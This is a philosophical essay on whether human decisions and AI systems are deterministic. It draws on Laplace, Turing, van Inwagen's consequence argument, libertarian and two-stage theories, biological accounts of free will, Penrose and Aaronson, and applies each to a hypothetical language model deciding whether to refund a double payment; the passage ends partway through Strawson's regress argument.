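# Whether human decisions are deterministic, and what that means for calling AI systems deterministic

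## What determinism means and how it enters arguments about AI

Determinism is the claim that the complete state of a system at one time, together with its laws, fixes every later state. Philosophers have argued over it for centuries, mostly because of what it would mean for human choice, and they now also argue about how it applies to computers. A running program looks like the clearest case of a determined system. People who doubt that an AI system could be dangerous, or that it could be an agent (something that can act for goals on the basis of internal representations of the world), sometimes cite this as a reason. A common reply is that human brains are deterministic too, apart from quantum effects. Both sides tend to use the word loosely, and it is easy to confuse "determined" with "predictable" or "repeatable".

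### The rule for the next state

Consider a system that changes in steps, and write s(t) for its complete state at step t. The system is deterministic if a single function f always gives the next state from the present one:

s(t+1) = f(s(t))

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes a toy machine of this sort. A wheel clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it, and a lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. With the lever off, f takes position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. With the lever on, f leaves the position unchanged.

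The definition needs the *complete* state because the wheel's position alone does not determine what happens next; the lever matters too. Either the state must include the lever, or the rule needs a second term for outside input: s(t+1) = f(s(t), i(t)). Like the wheel, an AI system that answers people's messages is at most determined given its inputs. Whether the whole exchange is determined depends on the people typing.

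Under indeterminism the same complete state and laws allow more than one later state. The usual way to write this is a stochastic rule, which gives only a probability for each possible next state:

P(s(t+1) | s(t))

Suppose the wheel is worn and sticks one time in ten. From position 1 it moves to position 2 with probability 0.9 and stays put with probability 0.1. (A deterministic rule is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.) This assumes that nothing else about the wheel determines when it sticks. If a chipped tooth on the cog does, then the description of the state was incomplete, and adding the tooth to it restores a deterministic rule.

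The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace argued in his *Essay on probabilities* of 1814 that events appear to happen by chance only because people don't know their causes. He thought the path of a single molecule in the air was as fixed as the orbit of a planet, and that the two differ only in how much people know about them. He imagined an intelligence that knows, for one instant, all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it, and can do the calculations. For this intelligence, later nicknamed Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain", in the future or in the past. Laplace made no exception for people. He wrote that even "the freest will" needs a motive that determines it, and that a will that acted in one situation but not in another exactly like it would produce an effect without a cause.

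### Predictable, caused, computable, reproducible

Laplace stated his claim in terms of what someone could foresee, and readers have conflated determinism with prediction ever since. Carl Hoefer argues in *Causal Determinism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) that for finite observers within the world, the two are "simply not logically connected at all".

A system is predictable if some observer can work out in advance what it will do. Hoefer's example of a deterministic system that can't be predicted is a frictionless billiard table with a rounded obstacle on it. Newton's laws fix the ball's path completely. Two shots in very slightly different directions stay close together while they hit only the straight cushions, but each bounce off the obstacle widens the gap. If each such bounce multiplied the gap by ten (a made-up figure), a millionth of a millimetre would become a metre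 after nine bounces. When tiny differences in the starting state quickly grow into large ones under deterministic laws, the behaviour is called chaos. Prediction can also succeed without determinism. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing about a radium atom fixes when it will decay, yet physicists predict the half-life of a lump of radium very accurately.

Radium also shows that an event can be caused without being determined. If a decaying atom sets off a Geiger counter, the decay caused the click, although nothing beforehand determined that a click would come at that moment. Everyday causes don't determine their effects either, because other events could interfere. Hoefer describes Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer because a football game has started on television. The game explains the trip, but a phone call with tragic news would have prevented it. Anything that determines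 the trip must include the state of everything that could interfere, which is why philosophers of science mostly talk about whole states and drop the word "causal".

A question is computable if some step-by-step procedure always gives the answer. In work published in 1937, Turing showed that no digital computer, even with unlimited memory, can correctly answer every question of the form "will this machine ever reply 'Yes'?" about other machines. This is true even though each of those machines follows its table of rules exactly, and anyone can compute its steps one at a time.

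Finally, reproducibility means that running a system again under matched conditions gives the same result. A coin tossed by hand can come up heads once and tails the next time. Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery (2007, reported by Hoefer) found that a coin lands the same way every time if one controls the start precisely and prevents interference. Hand tosses vary because a person cannot match the conditions, so the variation is not evidence of chance in the coin. Conversely, a lamp can light every time somebody presses the switch even if the particles inside it behave indeterministically, because chance at that scale averages out.

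It is therefore hard to infer indeterminism from erratic behaviour. The billiard ball's movements look random if we record only which quarter of the table it is in every thirty seconds, but a pattern appears if we record its position in two-centimetre squares every tenth of a second. The philosopher Patrick Suppes went further and concluded in 1993 that for some processes a deterministic and an indeterministic description fit equally well "no matter how many observations are made". John Winnie disputed that conclusion in 1997, and the billiard example does suggest that finer measurements sometimes settle the question. But human decisions are much harder to observe in detail than a billiard ball.

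Programmers use deterministic procedures, called pseudo-random number generators, to produce numbers that look random. A generator gives the same sequence every time it starts from the same number, the seed. A very small one multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. From the seed 1 it gives 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9 and so on, and it returns to 1 after sixteen steps. Practical generators take far longer to repeat, but they also compute each state from the previous one by a fixed rule, s(t+1) = f(s(t)).

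### The argument and the usual reply

The argument from determinism to the harmlessness of AI has three premises.

1. AI systems are deterministic.
2. Human decisions are not.
3. Only what is not determined can be an agent, or a danger in its own right.

So AI systems are neither agents nor dangers in their own right. (The last four words set aside the harm that people do with AI as a tool.)

Joaquim Couto's 2025 opinion essay *The Real War of the Century* states premise 1 directly: "AI systems are deterministic by construction." It then describes these systems as working through statistical inference and probability, within mathematical constraints. That description fits a stochastic rule as well as a deterministic one, so it does not by itself support the premise. Couto still worries that institutions will hand decisions to software and leave no person responsible for them.

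The conclusion about machines follows from premises 1 and 3 alone. Premise 2 keeps premise 3 from applying to people. Without it, premise 3 might imply that people are not agents either, and that a burglar whose actions are determined is not dangerous in his own right. The two halves of premise 3 also need separate support. An avalanche can kill people without being an agent, so even a sound argument that determined things are not agents would not show that they are not dangerous.

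Those who hold that a determined machine cannot be an agent accept all three premises. Most free-will sceptics, who think that nobody has the free will that would make them deserve blame or praise, either reject premise 2 or accept it but deny that some chance in the brain would make anyone free. Compatibilists, who think that free will can exist even if determinism is true, reject premise 3. So do people who look for agency at the level of beliefs and choices and consider the determinism of cells or logic gates irrelevant. Whether premise 1 is true depends partly on how a system is built, since language models commonly choose their words by a random draw.

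The reply that human brains are deterministic too, apart from quantum effects, challenges premise 2. This alone does not show that machines can be agents, because someone who accepts premises 1 and 3 can agree and conclude that people are not agents either. The reply needs a further premise, that people plainly are agents and that some of them are dangerous. If they are also deterministic, premise 3 is false. Presumably most people who give the reply take that further premise for granted.

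The clause about quantum effects also assumes that quantum mechanics is indeterministic, which is not settled. The theory's central law, the Schrödinger equation, changes the wavefunction (the mathematical description of a quantum system) in a way that physicists normally take to be deterministic. Randomness enters only with an added assumption, that measurement makes the wavefunction "collapse" at random to one result. Two approaches avoid this randomness, and if either is right, quantum effects are not an exception to determinism. Many-worlds interpretations drop the collapse assumption. David Bohm's 1952 theory adds particles that always have definite positions and an equation that determines how they move. It gives the same predictions as the standard theory for non-relativistic systems, although, as Hoefer notes, it does not yet offer a replacement for the quantum field theories of modern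 particle physics.

Classical physics, which leaves out quantum effects, does not guarantee determinism either. In an example by the philosopher John Norton, a ball rests on top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's equations allow the ball to stay there forever or to start sliding at any moment in any direction, and they assign no probabilities to these outcomes. Some philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system. Most such failures of determinism depend on idealisations such as point-sized particles or unlimited speeds, and none involves a system that closely resembles a nerve cell.

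Hoefer imagines a world in which a particle pops into existence unpredictably once every thousand years within a huge volume of space, and everything else follows fixed laws. Determinism is strictly false there, but the exception is too small to change anyone's worries about free action. Much the same would be true of quantum chance in the brain if it never altered a choice, but not if the brain amplified it into different decisions. Computer chips are made of the same kind of matter as brains, so physics allows the same indeterminism in both. Any difference between people and machines in this respect would have to come from how each is built.

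### Lovelace's remark and Turing's answers

The idea behind premise 3 is older than electronic computers. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. She was writing about where the engine's results come from, not about physics. Still, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot counts her remark as an early form of the free-will problem for machines, along with one by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In 1949 Jefferson took a position close to premise 2, accepting that reflexes and determinism explain much of the nervous system but arguing that there was "a fringe left over" where free will may act.

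Turing discussed both writers in his 1950 paper on the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He first replied to Lovelace that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, meaning that with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could mimic any other machine that moves between definite states. If any such machine can originate things, the engine could have done so too. The evidence Lovelace had gave her no reason to believe this, but did not rule it out.

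Turing considered the complaint that a machine can never take anyone by surprise, and replied that machines surprised him all the time, largely because he did not calculate carefully enough what to expect. He called it a fallacy to suppose that someone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He was right, and the point shows that a machine's behavior can be determined even when people fail to predict it. But surprising someone requires less than originating something, since a pocket calculator can show a product its owner did not expect, and few people would say that it originated anything.

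Turing gives a better answer in the part of the paper on learning machines. He proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it, and observed that the teacher would often be largely unaware of what was going on inside. Lovelace's dictum depends on a programmer who knows what the orders amount to, and a machine taught this way has no such programmer. Learning also seems to change a machine's rules, which is paradoxical if fixed rules completely describe how the machine will react, whatever happens to it. Turing's solution was that the complete rules stay fixed and learning changes only more modest rules. In the notation above, f never changes, and what the machine has learned is part of the state s(t).

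The argument from continuity in the nervous system rests on the fact that nerve cells do not jump between a few definite states, and a small error about the size of an incoming impulse may make a large difference to the outgoing one. Turing agreed, and had already remarked that shifting one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Digital machines lack this sensitivity because their states are far enough apart for small errors not to matter, although changing one digit puts the machine in a different state and may change the output completely. A digital computer therefore could not predict exactly what a continuous machine would do, but Turing held that it could give the right *sort* of answer. Asked for the value of π, a continuous calculating machine gives a slightly inexact figure. A digital computer could imitate it by picking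 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 or 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and the interrogator would have great trouble telling the two apart. This reply concerns only what an interrogator can detect, which was all Turing wanted to settle, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks that agency depends on the inner process.

Turing's reply to the argument from informality of behaviour bears most directly on premise 2. The argument is that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every circumstance, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together, and so people cannot be machines. Turing separated rules of conduct, such as "stop at a red light", from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". People may lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still be governed by complete laws of behaviour, and no amount of searching could establish that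 there are no such laws. He had written a program for the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to a number not yet tried. If people cannot work out the law of a small deterministic program by watching it, their failure to find the law of a person's behaviour is poor evidence that there is none.

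Turing thought it was probably wise to give a learning machine a "random element", such as an instruction to throw a die and store the result, because it would help with search. To find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits (81), one can count up from 51 or try numbers at random. Turing regarded learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. Where many solutions exist, he preferred the random method, since a systematic search may have to go through a huge range without any solutions first. He noted that people sometimes say a machine with a random element has free will, though he would not use the phrase himself. An observer normally cannot tell whether the random element is real, because choices based on the digits of π look much the same.

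A year later, in the BBC radio talk *Can digital computers think?*, Turing (1951) said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but a programmed computer is "completely determined". He suggested that either the human feeling of free will is an illusion, or people do have free will but nothing in their behaviour shows it. He did not know how to decide between the two, but said that in either case a machine that imitates a brain must *appear* free. A designer could arrange this with a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, he said, although a determined machine would also do if onlookers did not know how it worked.

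Scholars disagree about what Turing thought this would achieve. Jack Copeland reads him as saying that a deterministic machine could convincingly imitate a brain, even one that is partly random. Proudfoot reads him as making the stronger claim that such a machine could really have free will, because whether something has free will depends partly on how observers respond to it. She also suggests that he refused to call the die-throwing computer free because a machine with a roulette wheel could have behaved differently only in the sense that the wheel might have stopped at another number.

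## The view that a determined machine cannot be an agent

If an agent need only represent the world and pursue goals, a determined machine can be one. A chess program represents the board and picks moves that tend to win. People who think determinism excludes agency also require that the outcome be up to the agent at the time of acting. The philosopher Helen Steward defends this requirement in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), arguing that to act is to settle a question that was open until then. When a woman waves, she settles whether her arm goes up. If determinism is true, the state of the world before her birth had already settled that, leaving her nothing to settle. Steward counts many animals as agents, not only beings with a conscience, but she holds that a system does not act if its behavior is merely the outcome of earlier events.

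To compare the theories on the same machine, suppose a company uses a language model to answer letters about bills, and the model detects that a customer has paid twice. Its next word will be either "refund" or "keep". A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a separate routine called the sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities. If "refund" has a probability of 0.7 and "keep" has 0.3, the sampler takes a number between 0 and 1 and writes "refund" if the number is below 0.7. In the *seeded model*, the number comes from a pseudo-random generator, so the letter, the model's learned parameters and the seed fix the answer.

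A *quantum model* would replace the generator with a device that fires single photons at a half-silvered mirror and records which way each one goes. If quantum events really are random, both words remain possible until the device produces its number. The probabilities are the same as before, so nobody could tell from the replies which model produced them.

### The consequence argument

Incompatibilism is the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Its best-known defence is the consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen set out in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). He reasoned that if determinism is true, people's acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past. Neither of those is up to anyone, so the acts are not up to anyone either.

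The formal version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) presents it, uses two symbols. □p means that p is logically necessary. Np means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. Two rules govern N:

- Alpha: from □p, infer Np.
- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Alpha is hard to dispute, since nobody has a choice about logic. Under Beta, if nobody has a choice about a fact, nobody has a choice about its consequences. Van Inwagen supported Beta with examples. In one, nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes or whether the explosion would end all life on earth, so nobody has a choice about whether all life on earth ends.

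Let H describe the complete state of the world at some time before there were any agents, and let L state all the laws of nature. P can be any truth, and here it is "Ruth keeps the money", where Ruth is a human clerk who finds the same double payment.

1. □((H and L) → P). This is what determinism means.
2. □(H → (L → P)), which is step 1 rearranged.
3. N(H → (L → P)), from 2 by Alpha.
4. NH, because nobody has a choice about the remote past.
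5. N(L → P), from 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NP, from 5 and 6 by Beta.

So Ruth had no choice about keeping the money. The past and the laws could have been different, but nobody could make them different, and the same is true of P. This does not mean that P is logically necessary, and it would be a fallacy to infer that it is.

For the seeded model, H can be the customer's letter, the parameters and the seed, all from a much more recent past, and L can be the rules of the program. N must then mean that *the model* has no choice, because engineers did have a choice about the program and perhaps about the seed. With that change, each step has a counterpart, and writing "keep" is not up to the model. For the quantum model, the argument fails at step 1, because H and L no longer entail what it writes. That doesn't make the model free, because van Inwagen's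 argument implies only that a free choice must be undetermined, and the decay of a radium atom may be undetermined too.

### Objections to rule Beta

Compatibilists first attacked Beta through the meaning of "can". Suppose "Ruth can refund the money" means "if Ruth tried to refund the money, she would". Then the argument's premises are true, because she would fail if she tried to change the past or the laws, but its conclusion is false, because she would succeed if she tried to make the refund. Incompatibilists replied that Beta is more plausible than any such definition. Even many compatibilists had given up the simplest definitions, because a man with a phobia of spiders might be unable to bring himself to try to pick one up, even though he would succeed if he tried. *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'* (Sekatskaya and Schurz, 2021) defends a more demanding definition, which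 also requires free actions to cohere with the agent's personality.

A purely logical objection was more damaging. Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that anyone who accepts Alpha and Beta must also accept that Np and Nq together imply N(p and q). The sentence "if p, then if q, then p and q" is necessarily true, so Alpha allows N in front of it, and two uses of Beta remove first p and then q. Suppose nobody tosses a fair coin, though somebody could have. The coin doesn't land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same is true of tails. But somebody did have a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, because tossing it would have made it land one way or the other. Beta is therefore invalid, as van Inwagen conceded in 2000.

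Van Inwagen repaired the argument by strengthening N. Np now means that p is true and nobody could ever have done anything such that, if they had done it, p *might* have been false. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because somebody could have tossed it, and then it might have landed heads. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield had suggested a different repair in 1998. They combined the past and the laws in one premise, N(H and L), and replaced Beta with a weaker rule: if nobody has a choice about a fact, nobody has a choice about anything that the fact logically entails. *How to Make Beta Better* uses a formal logic of "if it had been the case that" to argue that van Inwagen's repaired version is valid. If it is valid, a compatibilist has to reject one of its premises.

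David Lewis had already shown in 1981 how to do that. Suppose that determinism is true and that Ruth kept the money but was able to refund it. If she had refunded it, then either the past or the laws would have been at least slightly different. Lewis pointed out that this can be taken in two ways:

- Ruth was able to do something such that, if she had done it, the past or the laws *would have been* different.
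- Ruth was able to do something that *would have caused* the past or the laws to be different.

A compatibilist is committed only to the first ability, which is to act in a way that would require a different past. The second, to change the past by acting, would be miraculous. The seeded model makes the first look less odd. If it had written "refund" given the same letter and parameters, the seed would have been different, but nobody concludes that writing "refund" would have changed the seed.

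Lewis's distinction stops the argument from working as a proof, but it may not persuade someone who takes "Ruth could have refunded the money" to mean that she could have done so with the past and the laws unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that this is a natural way to understand human limits. Compatibilists and incompatibilists still disagree about what "could have" requires. Compatibilists consider whether the act depends on the agent's reasons, while incompatibilists consider whether the same past could have led to a different act.

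### Where libertarians put the chance

Libertarians in this debate (the name is unrelated to the political doctrine) are incompatibilists who think that people have free will. Their view requires chance somewhere in the process of choosing, and they disagree about where.

Robert Kane places indeterminism in the choice itself, though only in some choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* explains that Kane requires "ultimate responsibility", which means that if an act was determined, the person must have helped to bring about whatever determined it through an earlier, undetermined act. A clerk whose honesty leaves her no alternative to giving a refund can still be responsible for it if her earlier choices helped to make her honest. Some choices must be undetermined to avoid an endless regress, and Kane calls these self-forming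 actions.

A typical case is a moral conflict in which Ruth believes she ought to refund the money but also wants the credit for a good month's figures. She makes an effort to resist temptation, and the strength of this effort is indeterminate, roughly as a particle in quantum mechanics has no exact position and momentum. It can be undetermined whether her effort succeeds, just as it can be undetermined whether such a particle gets through a barrier. Kane adds that whichever way she chooses, she does so for a reason and without compulsion, and that the choice itself settles which reason she most wants to act on.

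The quantum model doesn't fit this description, because it finishes weighing the alternatives in a fully determined calculation before the device does anything. No effort is under way whose success depends on the photon, though the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 may look like a divided will. Kane can therefore deny that the model performs a self-forming action. An engineer could bring the model closer by feeding quantum noise into the calculation of the probabilities. Kane would then have to say whether anything in that calculation amounts to trying, and he could not settle that from the physics of the noise.

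Two-stage theories, which go back to William James, put the chance earlier. Chance affects what comes to mind, and the agent then chooses. In Alfred Mele's version, it may be undetermined which of Ruth's beliefs come to mind while she deliberates. For example, she may or may not remember that the customer has just lost his job. The beliefs that do come to mind determine her judgement about what is best, and that judgement determines her decision. Mele argues that she loses no significant control over the decision this way, since even in a determined world people don't control everything that occurs to them. Yet nothing outside her ever makes the decision inevitable, and he calls this "ultimate control".

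If the quantum model answers in a single word, chance enters too late for a two-stage theorist, because the random draw picks the answer after the model has weighed the options. But many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the sampler draws every token of it. An early draw can affect whether the reasoning mentions the customer's lost job, which changes the probabilities of "refund" and "keep" at the end. Engineers can also have a model draft ten replies, score them by a fixed procedure and send the best, so that chance generates the options and something like judgement selects among them. A two-stage theorist has to accept that such a system, with the photon device in place, meets the requirement of indeterminism. That leaves the question of whether the system has beliefs and makes judgements, which a compatibilist would also ask about the seeded model.

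Other libertarians think that chance among events is never enough for a free decision, wherever it occurs. They hold that the *agent* causes the decision, and that this does not reduce to events in the agent causing it. They would look in the quantum model for a cause other than the calculation or the photon. It is unclear what could count as finding one, in the machine or in Ruth. Some philosophers try to make the idea less mysterious by arguing that all causation is fundamentally causation by things, including electrons and oak trees. But then an electron may also be an undetermined source of what it does, and purpose would have to be what distinguishes a person.

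### The luck objection

In 2000 van Inwagen, himself a libertarian about free will, imagined God returning the universe a thousand times to the moment just before an undetermined choice and letting it run on. Suppose Ruth refunds the money in about 700 of the replays and keeps it in about 300. Everything about her, including her character, reasons and effort, is the same in every replay up to the choice, so nothing about her explains why she refunds the money in some and keeps it in others. The difference looks like luck, and it is hard to see how she could deserve blame for bad luck.

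Engineers can run this experiment on the quantum model. If they restore the same letter and parameters a thousand times, the device gives about 700 refunds. Few people would praise the model for the refunds and blame it for the other runs. Van Inwagen called a closely related argument the *Mind* argument, after the journal that often printed it. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes him as saying that its proponents conclude that free will "entails determinism", because an act that happens by chance is not under anyone's control.

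Christopher Franklin and others answer that Ruth's reasons do explain her choice. Her wish to act rightly made a refund more likely and caused the one she made, without guaranteeing it. If she had kept the money, her wish for good figures would have explained that. This is a fair account of probabilistic causes, but it applies equally well to the quantum model. If the letter mentions that the company is short of cash, and this raises the probability of "keep" from 0.1 to 0.3, the mention helps to explain why the model outputs "keep". So if the answer shows that Ruth's choice was not pure luck, it also shows that the model's output was not.

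Kane argues that a person can be responsible for an undetermined outcome if she was trying to bring it about. Suppose a man strikes a glass tabletop to break it, and it is undetermined whether the glass will shatter. If it does, he may well be responsible, because he was trying to break it. This explains how Ruth can be responsible when she resists temptation, but not when she gives in, since she was not trying to give in. Kane therefore proposed that in a moral conflict a person makes two efforts at once, one towards each choice, so that she was trying to make whichever choice she ends up making. Critics object that it would be irrational to try for two incompatible choices at once. They also point out that the man is responsible for the broken table only because he was free in striking it, so the efforts must be free too.

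Kane says that people are responsible for their efforts because their earlier free choices shaped those efforts. This can't explain responsibility for the earliest free choices, since no earlier ones shaped them. For these, he and Mele suggest that people start out with only a little responsibility. A little boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves a bit of credit, even if there was a chance until the last moment that he would take it. That seems right, but it doesn't explain how the chance contributed to his responsibility, since a compatibilist would give him the same credit in a determined world.

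Two-stage theorists have a better answer to luck, because on their view chance operates only before the agent decides. But if it was not up to Ruth which thoughts came to mind, or that those thoughts would lead to her decision, then by a principle much like Beta, the decision was not up to her either. Two-stage theorists must reject that principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what reason they then have for being incompatibilists at all. The consequence argument, which was the main reason for wanting chance, depends on a rule of that kind.

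Libertarians also have to explain what chance adds, since the quantum model has the same probabilities as the seeded one and computes them in the same way. Kane's answer is that an undetermined agent has dual control, meaning that she can exercise control in either of two directions. But even if the device gives the model two directions, it gives the model no control over which one it takes.

### Organisms that use randomness

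Some biologists accept that chance alone doesn't make a decision free, but argue that living things make use of it. Brembs (2010), in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, starts from the fact that predictable animals get eaten. Many fish flee a sudden change of pressure by bending into a C shape away from it. The tentacled snake exploits this reflex by making a disturbance with the rear part of its body, so that the fish darts into its mouth. Cockroaches are harder to predict because they run from a puff of air at an angle that varies too much for a predator to anticipate.

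Variable behaviour is also less efficient, so on this account brains have to regulate it. Animals become more variable in new situations and less so with practice, and the variation in fruit flies doesn't look like plain noise. Brembs combines these findings with a two-stage model, in which the first stage is "free" and the second "willed", and concludes that free will is a matter of degree. He thinks brains are unstable enough to amplify tiny disturbances, and that it doesn't matter whether these come from quantum randomness or just from heat.

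Brembs's theory gives two different answers about the test case. He writes that an animal is the agent of a behaviour as long as no sufficient cause of it comes from outside the organism. The seeded model meets this condition if its seed is stored inside it, because the customer's letter alone does not fix the reply. The photon device would then make no difference. But he also says that it would make no sense to credit an organism with behaviour that could be traced through a chain of causes to the origin of the universe. By that standard, the seeded model is not an agent, and neither is an animal whose noise is determined. Brembs avoids the contradiction by holding that quantum physics has refuted determinism, but physicists do not all agree that it has.

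The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell gives physical openness a larger role. In *Free Agents* (2023), he argues that low-level physics doesn't completely fix what a living thing does next, which leaves room for the organism's organization to make a difference. Nervous systems can suppress noise when an animal needs to be reliable and exploit it when the animal needs new options. The animal then selects an option based on what the patterns of activity in its brain mean to it, such as food or danger, because evolution and learning have built its circuits to respond to that meaning. Mitchell, too, draws on James's two stages.

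On this theory the seeded model lacks the openness that agency needs. The quantum model has the openness, but that is only half of what Mitchell requires. Its purposes would also have to be its own, as an animal's are because it has to keep itself alive, and a photon device gives a model nothing of that sort to pursue. One may still ask why the openness has to be physical, if it is the organisation that does the choosing. (Christian List replies to arguments of this kind that openness at the level of choices is enough.)

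Noble and Noble (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, come closest to discussing the test case directly. They compare choice to the immune system. When an unfamiliar invader appears, immune cells sharply raise the mutation rate in a small region of the DNA that codes for antibodies. This produces many variants, and an antibody only has to fit the invader well enough. They speculate that noise in the nervous system similarly generates possible responses, which the organism compares with the problem it faces. An observer can't predict the choice, because nobody can predict which responses the noise will generate, but the choice can still make sense afterwards. They think agency is more like poker than chess, because in poker each player guesses what the others will guess.

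Noble and Noble conclude that an AI system which "merely includes stochasticity without the harnessing process" is a tool, because people put the randomness there. That makes the quantum model a tool, but the argument combines two reasons. The first is that the randomness came from people. Organisms didn't design their own use of noise either, since evolution gave it to them, and the model's 0.7 and 0.3 come from training rather than from an engineer writing them down. The second, stronger reason is that organisms use noise at many levels, from the channels in cell membranes up to social life, while the quantum model uses it in one place. However, a model that drafts ten replies and picks the best harnesses chance to some extent, and Noble and Noble do not say how many levels would be enough. They allow that somebody might build an artificial agent one day, and they want governments to regulate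 the research that could lead to it.

All three theories face the same difficulty. The benefits they describe come from variation that is hard to predict and from good selection among the results. A good pseudo-random generator supplies such variation as well as a photon does. A cockroach that chose its escape angle with a hidden seed would survive just as often, as long as no predator could work out the seed. The biology therefore gives much more reason to care about how a system uses variation than about whether the variation is undetermined.

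### Penrose and thought that no program could carry out

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has a different reason for denying that computers can think as people do. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that human understanding is non-computable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure could reproduce it. A non-computable process need not involve chance. In the rule s(t+1) = f(s(t)), f could be a function that no program can calculate, and the system would still be deterministic.

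Penrose relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, there is a true arithmetical sentence, called a Gödel sentence, that the rules cannot prove. Suppose a mathematician recognises truths by following some such set of rules, F. If she can see that F never leads to a falsehood, she can also see that the Gödel sentence for F is true. But F cannot prove that sentence, so she recognises a truth that F cannot establish. The same reasoning applies to any other set of rules, so no program can fully reproduce how she recognises mathematical truths.

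The argument is weakest in assuming that she can see that F never leads to a falsehood. Rules that described a mathematician's brain would be enormously complicated, and she might have no way to tell whether they were free of contradictions. Real mathematicians also make mistakes. Replying to a similar argument in 1950, Turing wrote that people had asserted without proof that human intellect has no such limits. Most logicians who have discussed Penrose's argument reject it for reasons like these.

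Penrose has to say the same about the quantum model as about the seeded one. Almost certainly, no program could generate a given endless string of truly random digits, so the photon device does supply something non-computable in a narrow sense. But Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that adding a fair random source to a computer does not enlarge the range of problems it can solve. Roughly, an ordinary computer can work through every way the random digits might fall and see which answer comes up most. Penrose knew that ordinary quantum randomness would not be enough, so he proposed new physics in which gravity collapses the wavefunction according to a non-computable law. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that brains use this process in tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells.

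### Aaronson on people whom nobody can copy

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) proposed that quantum physics might separate people from computers without requiring any non-computable physical law. He too regards ordinary randomness as irrelevant. Physicists know the exact odds of radioactive decay, and a person whose choices followed known odds would seem no freer than a determined one. He focuses instead on what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can state even the odds.

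Physics might supply such uncertainty through the no-cloning theorem. No procedure can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, and measuring the state generally disturbs it. Aaronson's "freebits" are quantum bits from the early universe whose states no one can know, even as probabilities, because nothing has recorded them since. A freebit could alter a decision if it affected whether a channel in a nerve cell opened and the brain amplified the effect. Anyone trying to predict that decision, or to build an exact duplicate of the person, would have to learn the freebit's state beforehand, which they could not do without disturbing it. Aaronson offered this as a speculation worth testing, and it fails if brains don't amplify such small effects.

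He cared about copying because many puzzles about identity depend on it. Suppose a machine scanned Ruth, sent the information to Mars, built a perfect duplicate there and destroyed the original. It is hard to say whether she would have travelled or died. If the machine built two duplicates, she could not say beforehand which one she should expect to be. If someone ran a simulation of her twice with the same inputs, it is unclear whether there would be two experiences or one. These situations can easily arise with software. But if freebits affect what people do, no one can copy a person exactly enough to raise these puzzles.

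This could also matter for moral status. Deleting a program may be no worse than pausing it if someone can restore it from a backup and resume it from the same point. Killing a person destroys something that nobody can restore. The argument gives a reason to treat the two differently, but not to treat the program as worthless, since a program that suffers would do so whether or not somebody has a backup. Freebits would also not be enough to make something an agent, since a thunderstorm might amplify them too. Aaronson separates the large question of "free will" from the more modest "freedom" from prediction, which he thinks physics could investigate.

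The quantum model's engineers prepare the photons in a known state, so they know the odds at the mirror, and anyone with a copy of the parameters can calculate that "refund" has a probability of 0.7. They can install the same parameters on a thousand machines. They can also record the device's numbers and feed them back in later, and the model will write exactly the same reply. Replacing the photons with freebits would make the odds unknowable in advance, but a recording would still allow an exact replay, because every number enters the program through one point. If freebits affect a brain, they presumably do so through a vast number of nerve cells, with no single place where anyone could record them.

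## The view that neither people nor machines are free

Free-will sceptics deny that anyone is free enough to deserve blame or praise, whether or not chance affects what the brain does. On this view, the clerk Ruth and the language model that answers the same letters are equally unfree. Sceptics can still accept that people make choices and cause harm.

### Strawson's regress

The philosopher Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, defends scepticism without relying on any claim about physics. His target is "true" moral responsibility, which he explains through the story of heaven and hell. If people had it, it would at least make sense to suppose that eternal torment or eternal bliss could be a just return for what they did. Many atheists, he notes, believe that they are responsible in this way. Applied to Ruth, who keeps the customer's money, the argument runs:

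1. Ruth acts for a reason, so what she does depends on how she is mentally, including her preferences and values.
2. To be truly responsible for the act, she must be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in some respects.
3. For that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
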